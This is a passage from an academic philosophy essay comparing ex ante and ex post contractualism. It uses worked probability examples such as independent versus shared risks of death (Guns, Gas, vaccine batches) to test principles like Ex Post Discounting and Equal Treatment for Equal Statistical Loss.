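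Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", because a larger number of hostages matters only by changing each person's odds. His justification does differ from an aggregative one, but when everyone has the same prospects, whatever is best for each person in expectation also produces the greatest expected total well-being. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues more generally that the ex ante view usually leads to the same principles as adding up everyone's well-being. Rüger therefore shows that Frick must sometimes sacrifice a life to prevent many minor injuries. An ex ante contractualist can accept this result, though, so it does not show that the single-person argument contains a mistake.

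The two views conflict when people's prospects differ. Frick imagines that a miner, Gareth, is trapped underground and will die unless we spend all our money on rescuing him. We could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would reduce a hundred other miners' risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and save two lives on average. Frick says we should rescue Gareth, because his complaint against certain death is much stronger than anyone's complaint against an extra 2 per cent risk. He says that ex post contractualists must let Gareth die, because they treat the two expected deaths as full complaints and then use numbers to break the tie.

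Rüger replies that contractualists of this kind need not treat an average as certain. The chance that at least two miners will die for lack of the safety work is only about 60 per cent, and an ex post contractualist can take that into account. He also denies that this would be the kind of aggregation contractualists object to. A larger workforce makes it more likely that some one person will die, whereas nobody in the glass boxes suffers the combined disfigurement.

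If there were a thousand other miners, the safety work would save about twenty lives, and Frick concedes that his view goes too far in requiring us to rescue Gareth. He says that other moral reasons, such as people's overall well-being, should then outweigh the contractualist ones. Rüger points out that ex post contractualists can do the same. They can say that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest complaint, but that saving a thousand lives does not justify a million paralysed legs. If so, neither Ashford's argument nor the vaccine cases give a decisive reason to prefer the ex ante view. Francis doubts that Frick's solution is stable. The additional reasons must let many deaths outweigh one death without letting many headaches outweigh it, and a theory that could explain this would leave little need for the ex ante view.

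### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to approve of Vaccine 2 without discounting anyone's death. His *risk-acknowledging* ex post contractualism lets people complain about both the harms they suffer and the risks they had to live under. He borrows an example from James Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith as the target. Smith can complain that Jones put him at risk whether or not the gun fires, and if it fires, he also has a complaint about his death. Contractualism allows these complaints to be added together because both belong to Smith.

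Suikkanen applies this to the vaccines by comparing Stephen, who dies under Vaccine 2, with Ben, who would have survived it unharmed. Under Vaccine 2, Stephen can complain about his death and about having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of it. Under Vaccine 1, Ben can complain about losing the use of his leg and about having faced a 100 per cent risk of losing it. Ben's risk is much more serious. If complaints about risk are strong enough, Ben's combined complaint outweighs Stephen's and we should choose Vaccine 2.

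Suppose that we measure the strength of a complaint about risk by multiplying the harm by its probability and by some weight *w*. On Rüger's scale, Ben's total complaint is then 2 + 2*w* and Stephen's is 8 + 0.008*w*. Ben's is stronger only if *w* is more than about 3, which means that his complaint about having been certain to lose the use of his leg must be more than about three times as strong as his complaint about losing it. It is hard to see what the extra complaint is about, since the risk was simply the certainty of the injury he has already complained about.

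If life with a paralysed leg is worth 9.5, *w* has to be above 18. A one-in-six chance of being shot dead, which is an expected loss of about 1.7, would then count for about 30, while death itself counts for only 10. Smith would have a much stronger complaint about being put at risk than about being killed, although Suikkanen allows that the complaint about risk may be much weaker. He could avoid this by measuring the seriousness of risks in some other way, and he deliberately leaves open how strong these complaints are. He says we can vary their strength to make his view match whatever verdicts we find plausible. This shows that an ex post contractualist can approve of the vaccine. But if we choose the weights to fit the verdict, they cannot also be our reason for thinking the verdict is correct.

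## Independent risks and the almost certain victim

Vaccine 2 is so likely to fail for at least one child that both sides can treat a death as certain. They cannot do this in the next case in Otsuka's sequence, which Steuwer calls Guns. The government can shoot down the comet with an automated weapons system, but the system also has a gun in the sky pointing at each of the forty million Californians. An indeterministic randomizer gives each gun a one-in-forty-million chance of firing and killing its target, and the guns fire independently. The alternative is still the Florida option, in which Bob Johnson loses a leg.

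Each Californian's risk in Guns is the same as in Wheel, but in Guns the risks are independent. Wheel is like a lottery in which forty million people each draw and keep a ticket from an urn of forty million. Only one ticket is red, so somebody must draw it. Guns is like a lottery that Rüger (2020) describes in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, in which people put their tickets back before the next person draws. Several people may draw the red ticket, or nobody may draw it.

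### How many people will die

Let *p* be each person's risk of death and *n* the number of people. Each survives with probability 1 − *p*. Because the risks are independent, we can multiply these probabilities to get the chance that everyone survives, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one death is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In Guns, (1 − 1/40,000,000)⁴⁰,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.368, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one Californian will die.

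To find the chance of at least two deaths, we also subtract the chance of exactly one. Any of the *n* people could be the only victim, each with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiplying by *n* gives about 0.368 again, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of at least two deaths. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could be the only two victims, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻², so the chance of exactly two deaths is about 18 per cent. That leaves an 8 per cent chance of at least three.

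### A victim who might not exist

The full-information argument for choosing Florida in Wheel was that a government that knew where the ball would land would choose Florida in every case. In Guns, a government that knew no gun would fire would choose California and spare Bob's leg. Because there is a 37 per cent chance that no gun will fire, the government cannot tell in advance what it would choose with full information, so the argument does not apply.

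Strictly speaking, it does not apply to Vaccine 2 either. There is a minute chance that the vaccine will work for every child, and a doctor who knew it would do so would choose it. Rüger relies on a similar principle, on which we should choose one option over another if we ought to prefer every possible outcome of the first to every possible outcome of the second. He admits that this principle may not apply when there is a minuscule chance of no harm, and suggests strengthening it slightly. This might cover Vaccine 2, but covering Guns would take a much bigger change, since the chance of no harm there is 37 per cent.

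Ex post views that give victims full complaints only when harm is guaranteed, such as Reibetanz's, have the same difficulty. Steuwer objects to her view with a coin toss that will benefit one of two people and harm the other. We can apply his objection to Adam and Bill, the two children who are going blind. Suppose that a coin decides which of them the risky medicine will leave severely impaired. Someone who cares especially about whoever ends up worse off would still give them the safe medicine. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the coin lands on its edge, and that both children would then see perfectly. Harm is no longer guaranteed, so a view of this kind has to go by each child's prospects. These are better with the risky medicine, so the view now recommends it. It is hard to believe that such a remote possibility could change which medicine the children should get.

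Rüger makes the same point with a villain who plays Russian roulette on six people. He loads one bullet into a six-chamber gun and fires once at each person in turn. It seems certain that exactly one of them will die, but any gun might misfire. Rüger adds that it is hardly ever rational to be completely certain about a future event. If so, guaranteed harm may exist only in philosophers' examples, and anyone who allows full complaints only when harm is guaranteed is in practice an ex ante contractualist.

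Reibetanz could reply that a harm counts as certain once its probability reaches some threshold, say 99 per cent. If each person independently faces a one in forty million risk of death, the chance of at least one death reaches 99 per cent in a population of about 184 million. Her view would discount each person's complaint to one forty-millionth of its full strength just below that size, but give the victim a full complaint just above it. Adding one person to the population could therefore make the strongest complaint forty million times as strong.

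### Complaints for ranked positions

Otsuka's rule avoids this jump, because the chance that somebody dies rises smoothly with the population. On the scale used for Dust, the complaint in Guns is about 6,321. That is still much stronger than Bob's 1,000, so the government should choose Florida.

But it is not obvious who has this complaint. The 63 per cent risk is for California as a whole, and each resident's own risk is still one in forty million. Contractualists compare the complaints of individuals, so an ex post contractualist needs something to stand in for an individual. Steuwer proposes using ranked positions such as "the worst-off Californian".

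Suppose, for example, that a state has only three residents, each with an independent one-in-three risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Guns. We list the possible outcomes and, in each one, rank the residents by the strength of their complaints. We break ties by some other criterion, such as alphabetical order. We then follow each place in the ranking across all the outcomes, even though different people may fill it.

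| Number of deaths | Probability | Worst-off | Second worst-off | Third worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8/27 | lives | lives | lives |
| One | 12/27 | dies | lives | lives |
| Two | 6/27 | dies | dies | lives |
| Three | 1/27 | dies | dies | dies |
| **Chance of death** | | **19/27** | **7/27** | **1/27** |

Finally, we discount each position's complaint by the chance that whoever fills it will not be harmed. Steuwer calls this rule *Ex Post Discounting*. The worst-off resident dies in every outcome except the one where nobody dies, so they have 19/27 of a full complaint.

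Let *D* be the number of deaths. In general, whoever fills position *k* dies if and only if at least *k* people die, so the complaint of position *k* is the badness of death multiplied by P(*D* ≥ *k*). We have already worked out the first three of these probabilities for Guns.

| Position in Guns | Chance that its occupant dies | Strength of complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-off | 63.2% | 6,321 |
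| Second worst-off | 26.4% | 2,642 |
| Third worst-off | 8.0% | 803 |
| Fourth worst-off | 1.9% | 190 |
| Fifth worst-off | 0.4% | 37 |

In Wheel, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 10,000 and nobody else has any complaint. Ex Post Discounting therefore makes choosing California easier to justify in Guns than in Wheel, though with only Bob's leg at stake, the government should choose Florida in both cases. If Bob faced a much worse harm, giving him a complaint of 8,000, the government would still have to choose Florida in Wheel but could choose California in Guns.

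The probabilities for all the positions add up to the expected number of deaths. If three people die, the people in the first three positions die and everyone below them lives, so the number of positions whose occupants die is always equal to the number of deaths. The averages must then be equal too:

P(*D* ≥ 1) + P(*D* ≥ 2) + … + P(*D* ≥ *n*) = E(*D*) = *np*.

In the three-person state, the positions' chances of death add up to one (19/27 + 7/27 + 1/27). The chances in Guns also add up to one, and the five in the table alone come to more than 0.999. The expected number of deaths is *np* whether or not the risks are independent, because each person adds *p* to it. Linking people's risks therefore cannot change the total across all the positions, only how much of it falls on the worst-off position. A contractualist who looks for the strongest complaint ignores the other positions.

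Rüger compares options by the expected strength of the strongest complaint against them. When death is the only possible harm, this gives the same number as Ex Post Discounting for the worst-off position. Both approaches also work when the possible harms differ. Suppose a device will injure exactly one unknown person, with a 10 per cent chance of killing the victim and a 90 per cent chance of taking a leg. Whoever is worst off will suffer one harm or the other, so the expected complaint is 1,900, the sum of 1,000 for death and 900 for the leg. Otsuka's rule suggests weighting each harm separately by the chance that someone suffers it, which would leave two separate complaints of 1,000 and 900.

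Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, sketches a different kind of ex post discounting, based on how likely it is that anyone occupies a standpoint. In Guns, every Californian certainly exists and has a gun overhead, so this method would not discount their complaints about death. If it were the only discount, Clara would also have a full complaint about death against Vaccine 2, even if she were the only patient. An ex post contractualist who wants to let a single child take a good bet must also discount complaints for the improbability of the harm.

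### Is a definite death worse?

When two people die, an arbitrary tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order, decides which of them is worst off and which is second worst off. Yet only the complaint attached to the worst-off position counts against Bob's, so a possible second death makes no difference to the comparison. Victor Tadros offers a reason to accept something like this.

Tadros compares an option that is certain to kill exactly one person with a gamble that has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Tadros thinks we should choose the gamble because we have a special reason to avoid situations in which harm is certain. The gamble might kill two people, but he denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, since no single person suffers both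 losses.

Steuwer agrees that nobody suffers a double loss but does not see why this favours the gamble. A death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not somebody else dies too, yet Tadros's view implies that we have less reason to prevent a second death than a first. Steuwer thinks respect for separate persons requires us to consider each loss by itself, whatever happens to others. He concludes that the two options are equally good, and that ex post contractualists should regard Guns and Wheel as equally hard to justify. He calls the underlying principle Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which Ex Post Discounting cannot always satisfy.

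The gamble's worst-off position has a 75 per cent chance of death, and so a complaint of 7,500, compared with 10,000 if one death is certain. Ex Post Discounting therefore favours the gamble, as do Tadros and Rüger. Rüger considers two people who each face a 50 per cent risk of death, where either exactly one of them will die or their risks are independent. He chooses the independent risks because they are less likely to produce a victim, and doubts that a non-aggregative theory must let the chance of two deaths outweigh the lower chance of a victim.

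Rüger reaches this verdict without relying on Tadros's argument, which he finds "very speculative". This helps him handle the case in which the coin might land on its edge. If we have a special reason to avoid harm that is *certain*, that reason no longer applies when there is even the slightest chance of escape. On Rüger's view, a harm with a probability of 99.9999 per cent produces almost the same complaint as a certain one, so the possibility that a gun could misfire makes no important difference.

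Steuwer's objection still applies to Rüger's view. Suppose the gamble has killed one of the two people and we can still save the other. We would not think the survivor's life less important because somebody else had died, and neither would Rüger, since the survivor now has the strongest complaint. But before the gamble, the possibility that she would be the second to die added nothing to the strongest complaint against it. An ex post contractualist could use the additional deaths to break ties, as contractualists sometimes do with the swimmers on the rock, but that would not help here because 7,500 and 10,000 are not tied.

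### The county and the state

The chance of at least one death also depends on how many people a decision covers. Steuwer thinks this leads to absurd results, and illustrates the problem with a case he calls Water (County Level). A pollutant in California's groundwater will cause every resident to lose the little finger of the right hand. A chemical can neutralise the pollutant, but it gives each person an independent, objective one-in-forty-million risk of death. Each county has its own water system and decides for itself whether to use the chemical.

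Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents. The chance that the chemical will kill at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/40,000,000)⁴⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.1 per cent. If the loss of a finger counts as 200 on our scale, an ex post contractualist gets the following results.

| Who decides | Chance of at least one death | Strongest complaint against using the chemical | Strongest complaint against not using it | Verdict |
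| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santa Barbara County | 1.1% | 112 | 200 | Use it |
| State of California | 63.2% | 6,321 | 200 | Do not use it |

With these numbers, any authority with fewer than about 808,000 residents may use the chemical. Los Angeles County has over ten million residents, but Steuwer lets us suppose that several smaller authorities decide there. All of them may then use the chemical. If they all do, the chance that somebody in California will die is 63 per cent, the same as if the state had ordered it.

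Frick's argument about Clara also depended on the size of the group, but it enlarged the group by adding children. Here the same forty million people drink the same water at the same risk, and only the level of government changes. Steuwer says that ex post contractualism somehow produces a person with a complaint out of people who have none. If every unjustifiable risk wrongs someone, then the state would wrong a Californian by using the chemical while the counties would wrong nobody, and Steuwer asks who that Californian could be.

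The trouble arises because the ex post contractualist counts the number of people on only one side of the comparison. Adding residents makes it more likely that someone will die, but it doesn't make losing a finger any worse for the person who loses it. An ex ante contractualist avoids this because she ignores the number of people on both sides, so each complaint against the chemical is 0.00025 at either level. A utilitarian counts it on both sides, so the number of fingers grows in proportion to the expected number of deaths.

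Asking each county to take account of what happens in the rest of the state doesn't help if each takes the other counties' decisions as given. Suppose all the other authorities have used the chemical and nobody knows the results yet. The chance of at least one death in California is already 62.8 per cent, and using the chemical in Santa Barbara would raise that to 63.2 per cent. This adds only about 42 to the complaint of the worst-off Californian, even less than the 112 if the county acted alone. The counties' decisions look unjustifiable only if we assess them together.

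Scanlon's focus on principles offers a way to do that. Zameska distinguishes *act contractualism*, in which we ask whether someone could reasonably reject a particular act, from *principle contractualism*, in which we ask this about principles for the general regulation of behaviour. A principle contractualist could say that Santa Barbara is not entitled to a principle of its own. A principle that lets small authorities use the chemical applies to all of them, and together they will probably kill somebody. On this view, the county must refuse the chemical for the same reason as the state.

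This makes the verdicts consistent, but there is no obvious reason to consider only California. If the principle covers every place with polluted water, now and in future, following it will almost certainly kill someone eventually. The same is true of a principle that lets a doctor offer the chemical to a single patient who would rather keep her finger. Lazar raises the same worry in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* about justifiable trips to the store for popcorn and chocolate, since enough of them are sure to kill someone. An ex post contractualist who assesses principles this broadly would again have to ban driving.

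Zameska also mentions an objection by Hanoch Sheinman, who accuses principle contractualists of "principle worship" because following a principle may require them to give up an act that nobody could reasonably reject. Santa Barbara's residents might have this grievance. They would all lose a finger because people elsewhere would use the same principle, even though the chemical would very probably have saved every one of them.

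The ex post contractualist could instead accept that the two levels of government have different permissions. A state official who orders the use of the chemical knows that her order will probably kill someone, whereas a county official knows that hers almost certainly won't. Under Otsuka's rule, this difference matters. The ex post contractualist could then say that the state wrongs whoever dies, if anyone does. But the state's unjustifiable decision would have a 37 per cent chance of wronging nobody, so the ex post contractualist would have to accept that an unjustifiable risk can wrong nobody.

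This reply is consistent, but it would let California avoid the prohibition by handing the decision to its counties. The governor could calculate the 63 per cent before doing so, and the person the chemical killed would have faced the same risk whether the state or the counties decided.

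## A shared risk that kills everyone or no one

The governor weakens the strongest complaint against the chemical by splitting one decision among many authorities. The complaint weakens far more when everyone's fate depends on a single event. Steuwer adds such a case, Gas, to the end of Otsuka's sequence.

### Gas

The government can still stop the approaching comet in a way that makes Bob Johnson lose his leg. Its other option is now to release a gas that will drift to California. The gas might react there with another substance and become toxic, which would kill all forty million Californians. The reaction is indeterministic, with an objective probability of one in forty million. If it doesn't happen, the gas will harm nobody.

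Each Californian's risk is the same as in Wheel, where a ball is certain to kill exactly one person, and in Guns, where each gun has its own tiny chance of firing. The expected number of deaths is also the same, since a one-in-forty-million chance of forty million deaths averages out at one.

| | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each Californian's risk of death | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
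| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 63.2% | 0.0000025% |
| Largest possible number of deaths | 1 | 40 million | 40 million |
| Complaint of the worst-off position | 10,000 | 6,321 | 0.00025 |
| Complaint of the second worst-off position | 0 | 2,642 | 0.00025 |

The complaints come from Ex Post Discounting, which multiplies the badness of death by the chance that whoever fills a ranked position will die. Bob's complaint is still 1,000. An ex post contractualist must therefore choose Florida in Wheel and Guns, even though Bob will lose his leg, but may release the gas over California.

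In Gas, Bob's complaint is four million times as strong as anyone else's. We found the same ratio in Dust when we identified each resident by name, which led to a verdict that Otsuka and Steuwer both reject. In Gas, the ex post contractualist reaches that verdict by her own rule.

### The lowest possible chance of a death

Gas is an extreme case in a precise sense. Suppose that *n* people each face a risk of death *p*, and let *D* be the number who die. However we link their risks,

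*p* ≤ P(*D* ≥ 1) ≤ min(1, *np*).

The lower bound holds because if Charlotte Williams dies, somebody dies, so the chance that somebody dies is at least the chance that she does. For the upper bound, adding everyone's separate chances of death gives *np*. This sum counts the probability of an outcome with three deaths three times, so it is at least as large as the chance that somebody dies. That chance also cannot exceed 1, because it is a probability.

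The chance of a death equals its upper bound, *np*, only when no two people can die together, as in Wheel, because then the sum counts no outcome twice. It equals its lower bound, *p*, only when nobody can die without Charlotte Williams dying too. Since everyone's risk is the same, the same holds for each person, so the risk must be perfectly shared, meaning that everyone dies or no one does. Independent risks fall between the two bounds.

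We can also see this from the ranked positions, whose chances of death always add up to *np*. The worst-off position has the largest of these *n* chances, so its chance is at least the average, which is *p*. It equals this minimum only if all the positions have the same chance, as they do in Gas.

When *np* is at most 1, the upper bound is *n* times the lower bound. So for California, the strongest complaint can vary by a factor of forty million without any change in anyone's risk.

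Suppose the roulette wheel in the sky has forty million slots, each marked with one Californian's name. An engineer moves the name on one slot to another, so that one slot will now kill two people and the other nobody. Each name is still on exactly one slot, so everyone's risk and the expected number of deaths are unchanged. But the chance that somebody dies has fallen by one in forty million, and the complaint of the worst-off position has fallen by 0.00025. Moving all the names onto one slot would turn Wheel into Gas. Along the way, the complaint equals Bob's 1,000 when four million slots still have names on them, ten on each. The government must choose Florida while more slots than that are marked, but may choose California once fewer are, although nobody there is any safer than before.

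### Where the two views agree

Steuwer also points out that in Gas it no longer matters whose complaints we consider. Charlotte Williams, as a named person, has a complaint of 0.00025, and so do every other Californian and every ranked position. Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about whether to consider named people or ranked positions, but here they get the same answer.

In Gas, each ranked position belongs to one particular person. We rank people who are equally badly off in alphabetical order, and all Californians are equally badly off whether the gas is toxic or not, so the same person comes first in both outcomes. Steuwer objected to giving the worst-off position a complaint in Wheel because it was a compound of different people from different possible outcomes. In Gas, "the worst-off Californian" is a single person, so the president could go on television and justify the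 gas to any Californian by name.

The number of people exposed also stops mattering. If each person has a one-in-forty-million risk, the complaint of the worst-off position is as follows.

| People exposed | Independent risks | Shared risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 450,000 | 112 | 0.00025 |
| 40 million | 6,321 | 0.00025 |
| 400 million | 9,999.5 | 0.00025 |

This removes two objections to the ex post view. In the polluted groundwater case, the view allowed Santa Barbara County to use the chemical but not the state of California. If the chemical would be lethal either everywhere or nowhere, both could use it. Frick's argument about Clara is also no problem for the view when the vaccine would fail either for every child or for none, because adding one more child never reverses the verdict.

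The ex post view is no more lenient toward the gas than the ex ante view. An ex ante contractualist allows the government to choose California in Wheel, Guns and Gas. A utilitarian chooses Florida in all three, because an expected death is worse than a lost leg. Only the ex post contractualist's answer varies between the cases, because she is more lenient toward shared risks than toward independent ones.

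### Equal treatment

Steuwer thinks an ex post contractualist has a reason not to change sides. As he argued against Tadros, a death is just as bad however many other people die, so the possibility that several people will die should make up for the possibility that nobody will. His principle of Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss is that we should treat two options alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread over the outcomes.

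It conflicts with Ex Post Discounting in a few steps:

1. Wheel and Gas have the same expected number of deaths, and differ only in how the possible deaths are spread over outcomes.
2. By Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, the government must therefore protect Bob's leg in both cases or in neither.
3. By Ex Post Discounting, the strongest complaint against choosing California is 10,000 in Wheel and 0.00025 in Gas.
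4. Bob's complaint is 1,000, and the strongest complaint decides.
5. So the government must protect Bob's leg in Gas but not in Wheel, which contradicts the second step.

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *B* be the badness of death, and suppose that *np* is no greater than 1. The worst-off position has a complaint of *npB* if at most one person can die, but only *pB* if everyone would die together. With at least two people, some opposing complaint lies between these values, so it loses in the first case and wins in the second.

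The ex post contractualist could restore equal treatment of Wheel, Guns and Gas by adding up the complaints of all the positions instead of looking for the strongest, since the total is 10,000 in each case. But in Gas this means letting forty million tiny complaints outweigh one serious one. Steuwer says that Bob is then in the same position as Jones on the transmitter room floor, and the Californians in that of the football fans. Anyone who adds up the Californians' complaints would have to explain why the fans' annoyance can't be added up too.

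### Multiplying a complaint

Steuwer also considers Scanlon's suggestion that, although only individuals have complaints, the number of people on the other side can make it unreasonable to insist on one's own. An anonymous reviewer proposed a rule along these lines, in which we discount the complaint of each ranked position as before, then multiply it by the number of equally affected positions. In Gas, that gives every Californian a complaint of 0.00025 × 40,000,000, or 10,000, so the government must choose Florida.

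Steuwer replies that the same rule would leave Jones on the floor. Each of the five million fans has a complaint of 1, which the rule multiplies to 5,000,000. Calling the result an individual's complaint doesn't change the arithmetic, and anyone who wants to multiply in one case but not the other still has to find a difference between the two cases.

The rule has another problem, which Steuwer doesn't mention. In Guns, no two positions have exactly the same chance of death, so the rule has nothing to multiply and the strongest complaint remains 6,321, compared with 10,000 in Wheel and Gas. If Bob faced a harm that gave him a complaint of 8,000, the government would have to protect him in Guns but not in Gas, so the rule still doesn't treat the cases equally.

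Small changes to Gas have large effects too. Suppose that if the gas became toxic, it would kill a random number of Californians, with every number from one to forty million equally likely. No two positions would then have the same chance of death, and the strongest complaint would fall from 10,000 back to 0.00025. We could repair the rule by adding the different positions' complaints together, but then we would be counting expected deaths, as a utilitarian does.

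### Are risks of death special?

A football fan's complaint is about missing part of a match, which is trivial even when it is certain to happen, whereas a Californian's complaint is about death and is weak only because death is so unlikely. A partial aggregationist might therefore say that any risk of death is relevant to the loss of a leg, but that missing part of a match is never relevant to severe pain. We could then add up the Californians' complaints and still rescue Jones.

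Steuwer first replies that an ex ante contractualist could say the same. In Wheel, each Californian has his or her own complaint of 0.00025. If these complaints are relevant to Bob's, they add up to 10,000 and the government must choose Florida. Nobody has to appeal to "the worst-off Californian" or to a victim whom the wheel has not yet selected. An ex post contractualist who gives this answer therefore loses one of her main reasons for rejecting ex ante contractualism.

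This reply is weak as a defence of releasing the gas. It shows that we might not need the ex post view, but not that forty million small risks of death fail to outweigh the loss of a leg. Someone who cares more about the verdict than about which theory supports it could accept the reply. Francis also holds that small risks of death can be relevant to certain deaths, and rejects both standard views.

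Steuwer next replies by returning to the football fans. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of the match is as bad as a one-in-forty-million risk of death, so that both count as 0.00025. If we can spare either one person the risk or another person the missed football, we should be indifferent. If two people face the risk and one fan would miss the football, we should protect the two. But if one person faces the risk and a million fans would miss part of the match, we should spare the fans, because otherwise we would give tiny risks far too much weight. So it seems that we may add up complaints on both sides.

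Now suppose that fifty million fans will miss part of the match unless we expose forty million Californians to the gas. The fans' complaints add up to 12,500 and the Californians' to 10,000, so the fans' complaints outweigh the Californians'. Yet if one named person were certain to die, no number of fans could outweigh that person's complaint. One expected death therefore counts for less when no particular person is certain to die, although ex post contractualists wanted to give known and unknown victims equal respect.

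This comparison falls outside the principle that Steuwer says it violates, because a named person's certain death differs from Gas in how the risk is spread over people as well as in how the deaths are spread over outcomes. We can repair his argument by replacing the named person's case with Wheel, which differs from Gas only in how the deaths are spread over outcomes. An ex post contractualist gives the wheel's victim a full complaint of 10,000, which no number of football fans can outweigh, while in Gas fifty million fans are enough, so she fails to treat the two cases equally. She could avoid this by identifying people by name in both cases, but that would make her an ex ante contractualist, as the first reply predicted. With this change, I think it is Steuwer's best argument.

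His last reply draws on a case from Frances Kamm. We can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives. In Steuwer's variation, one of two dying people needs an ambulance, and calling it creates a tiny risk of death for somebody on the road. If every risk of death is relevant to a death, we must save the person who doesn't need the ambulance. Steuwer thinks we may ignore such a trivial risk. He concludes that equally strong complaints must be equally relevant, whether they concern a small risk of something terrible or the certainty of something minor.

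The ambulance case doesn't support quite so general a conclusion. Whether a complaint is relevant depends on what it competes with, and here it competes with a complaint about losing one's life. A partial aggregationist could say that tiny risks of death are irrelevant when set against the loss of a life but relevant when set against the loss of a leg. She could then decide Gas, for or against Bob, by counting the people exposed. She would still need to explain at what point such risks stop being relevant.

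### Accepting the verdict

Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist should allow the government to release the gas, and must therefore give up Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. He thinks this creates two problems for her. First, she can no longer say that a harm matters equally however many other people suffer it, since she gives more weight to the risk of a first victim than to that of any further victims. Second, she becomes biased against "statistical lives", the unknown people whom a policy can be expected to kill or save. Ex post contractualists usually make this charge against the ex ante view, but if they allow the release, the two views differ only in how biased they are.

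Not everyone will agree that the first drawback is a real one. Tadros and Rüger deny that a possible second death must make up for a lower chance of a first death. Zameska rejects equal treatment on other grounds, which concern whether there is an actual person to whom we owe a justification.

The charge of bias is less convincing. Otsuka objected to sending the dust to California because a real person there was going to die. In Gas, there will almost certainly be no such person. We can say that the government fails to save a statistical life only if we treat a one-in-forty-million chance of forty million deaths as though it were one death. Equal treatment requires us to do this, but the ex post contractualist has just denied that we should. Steuwer should be sympathetic to this answer. When critics accuse him of letting ten people die to save Bob's leg in the ten-ball version of Wheel, he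 replies that they are already assuming the ex post view, and that he is choosing between a leg and a slight reduction in many people's risks.

A more serious problem arises when the expected number of deaths can vary. Suppose another gas has a one in forty million chance of killing Charlotte Williams and could kill no one else. The strongest complaint against it is 0.00025, the same as in Gas, although the expected number of deaths is forty million times smaller. If the original gas had a 9 per cent chance of becoming toxic, the strongest complaint against releasing it would still be only 900. The government could then run a 9 per cent risk of killing everyone in California to save Bob's leg, even though the expected number of deaths is 3.6 million. If each person's risk were independent of the others', Bob's complaint would prevail only while the expected number of deaths was below about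 0.105.

Ex post contractualists can't avoid this by using numbers to break ties, because 900 and 1,000 are not tied. Partial aggregation helps, and Steuwer accepts that we may add up complaints that are relevant to the one they oppose. A complaint of 900 is surely relevant to one of 1,000, and forty million of them easily outweigh it. But suppose we discard complaints that are less than a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing one. A shared risk of 0.9 per cent gives each Californian a complaint of 90, which is too weak to count against Bob's, so the government could still release the gas even though the expected number of deaths would be 360,000.

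The ex post contractualist could also borrow Steuwer's suggestion that we may override contractualism to prevent a catastrophe. This would surely apply to a 9 per cent chance of forty million deaths. Whether it applies to the original gas depends on whether we count the forty million possible deaths, which would be a catastrophe, or the one expected death, which would not.

### One defect in every dose

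An ordinary vaccine can present the same problem as the gas used against the comet. In the programme that Francis describes, a vaccine protects a hundred million children from a serious disease and gives each an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. Suppose instead that all the doses come from a single production process, with a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden defect that would kill every child who has the vaccine.

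Each child's risk is still one in a million, and the expected number of deaths is still a hundred. If the disease counts as 500 on our scale, the ex post contractualist compares the following complaints.

| | Independent risks | One shared defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that no child dies | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.9999% |
| Strongest complaint against vaccinating | 10,000 | 0.01 |
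| Strongest complaint against not vaccinating | 500 | 500 |
| Verdict | Do not vaccinate | Vaccinate |

A parent who cares only about her own child has no reason to prefer one vaccine to the other, but the official running the programme has to reject the vaccine that will kill about a hundred children and approve the one that might kill a hundred million.

Real production would probably lie in between, with separate batches, each of which might be defective. If each batch independently has a one-in-a-million chance of killing every child who receives it, the chance that some child dies rises with the number of batches. With a hundred batches of a million doses, the strongest complaint against vaccinating is about 1. With 100,000 batches of a thousand doses, it is about 952, and the official must cancel the programme. The verdict changes at about 51,000 batches, or roughly 1,950 children per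 batch. A manufacturer could therefore make its vaccine permissible by producing it in larger batches, even though any defect would then kill more children.

Approving of the shared-defect vaccine is not a mistake in itself. Most people would approve of the vaccine with independent risks as well, and Frick's argument supports both. But the ex post contractualist needs to explain why she treats them so differently. She can say that the vaccine with independent risks is certain to leave somebody with a full complaint, whereas the shared-defect vaccine will almost certainly harm nobody. This reasoning gives no weight to how many children would die if the unlikely defect occurred.

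Steuwer explicitly compares Bob's case with a vaccine case of his own. A disease will give every Californian a limp for two months. A vaccine will prevent this, but it has a one-in-four-million chance of killing each person who receives it. He notes that an American is more than twenty-two times as likely to be struck by lightning in their lifetime as to be killed by this vaccine. Most of us would approve of the vaccine, although we expect it to kill ten people. Many of us would also sacrifice Bob's leg to save ten unknown people, and would save his leg rather than prevent everyone's limp. These three preferences form a circle, so whichever option we choose, we prefer another.

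An ex post contractualist avoids the circle, but her ranking of the options depends on whether the vaccine would cause independent deaths or kill everyone through a single defect. Suppose a temporary limp counts as 50. If the deaths are independent, the complaints are about 10,000 against the vaccine, 1,000 against the loss of Bob's leg and 50 against the limp, so she must leave forty million people limping. If a single defect would kill everyone, the complaint against the vaccine is only 0.0025. She can then approve of the vaccine, as Steuwer wants, but she must also prefer this risk of killing everyone to the loss of Bob's leg.

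### What people think about large accidents

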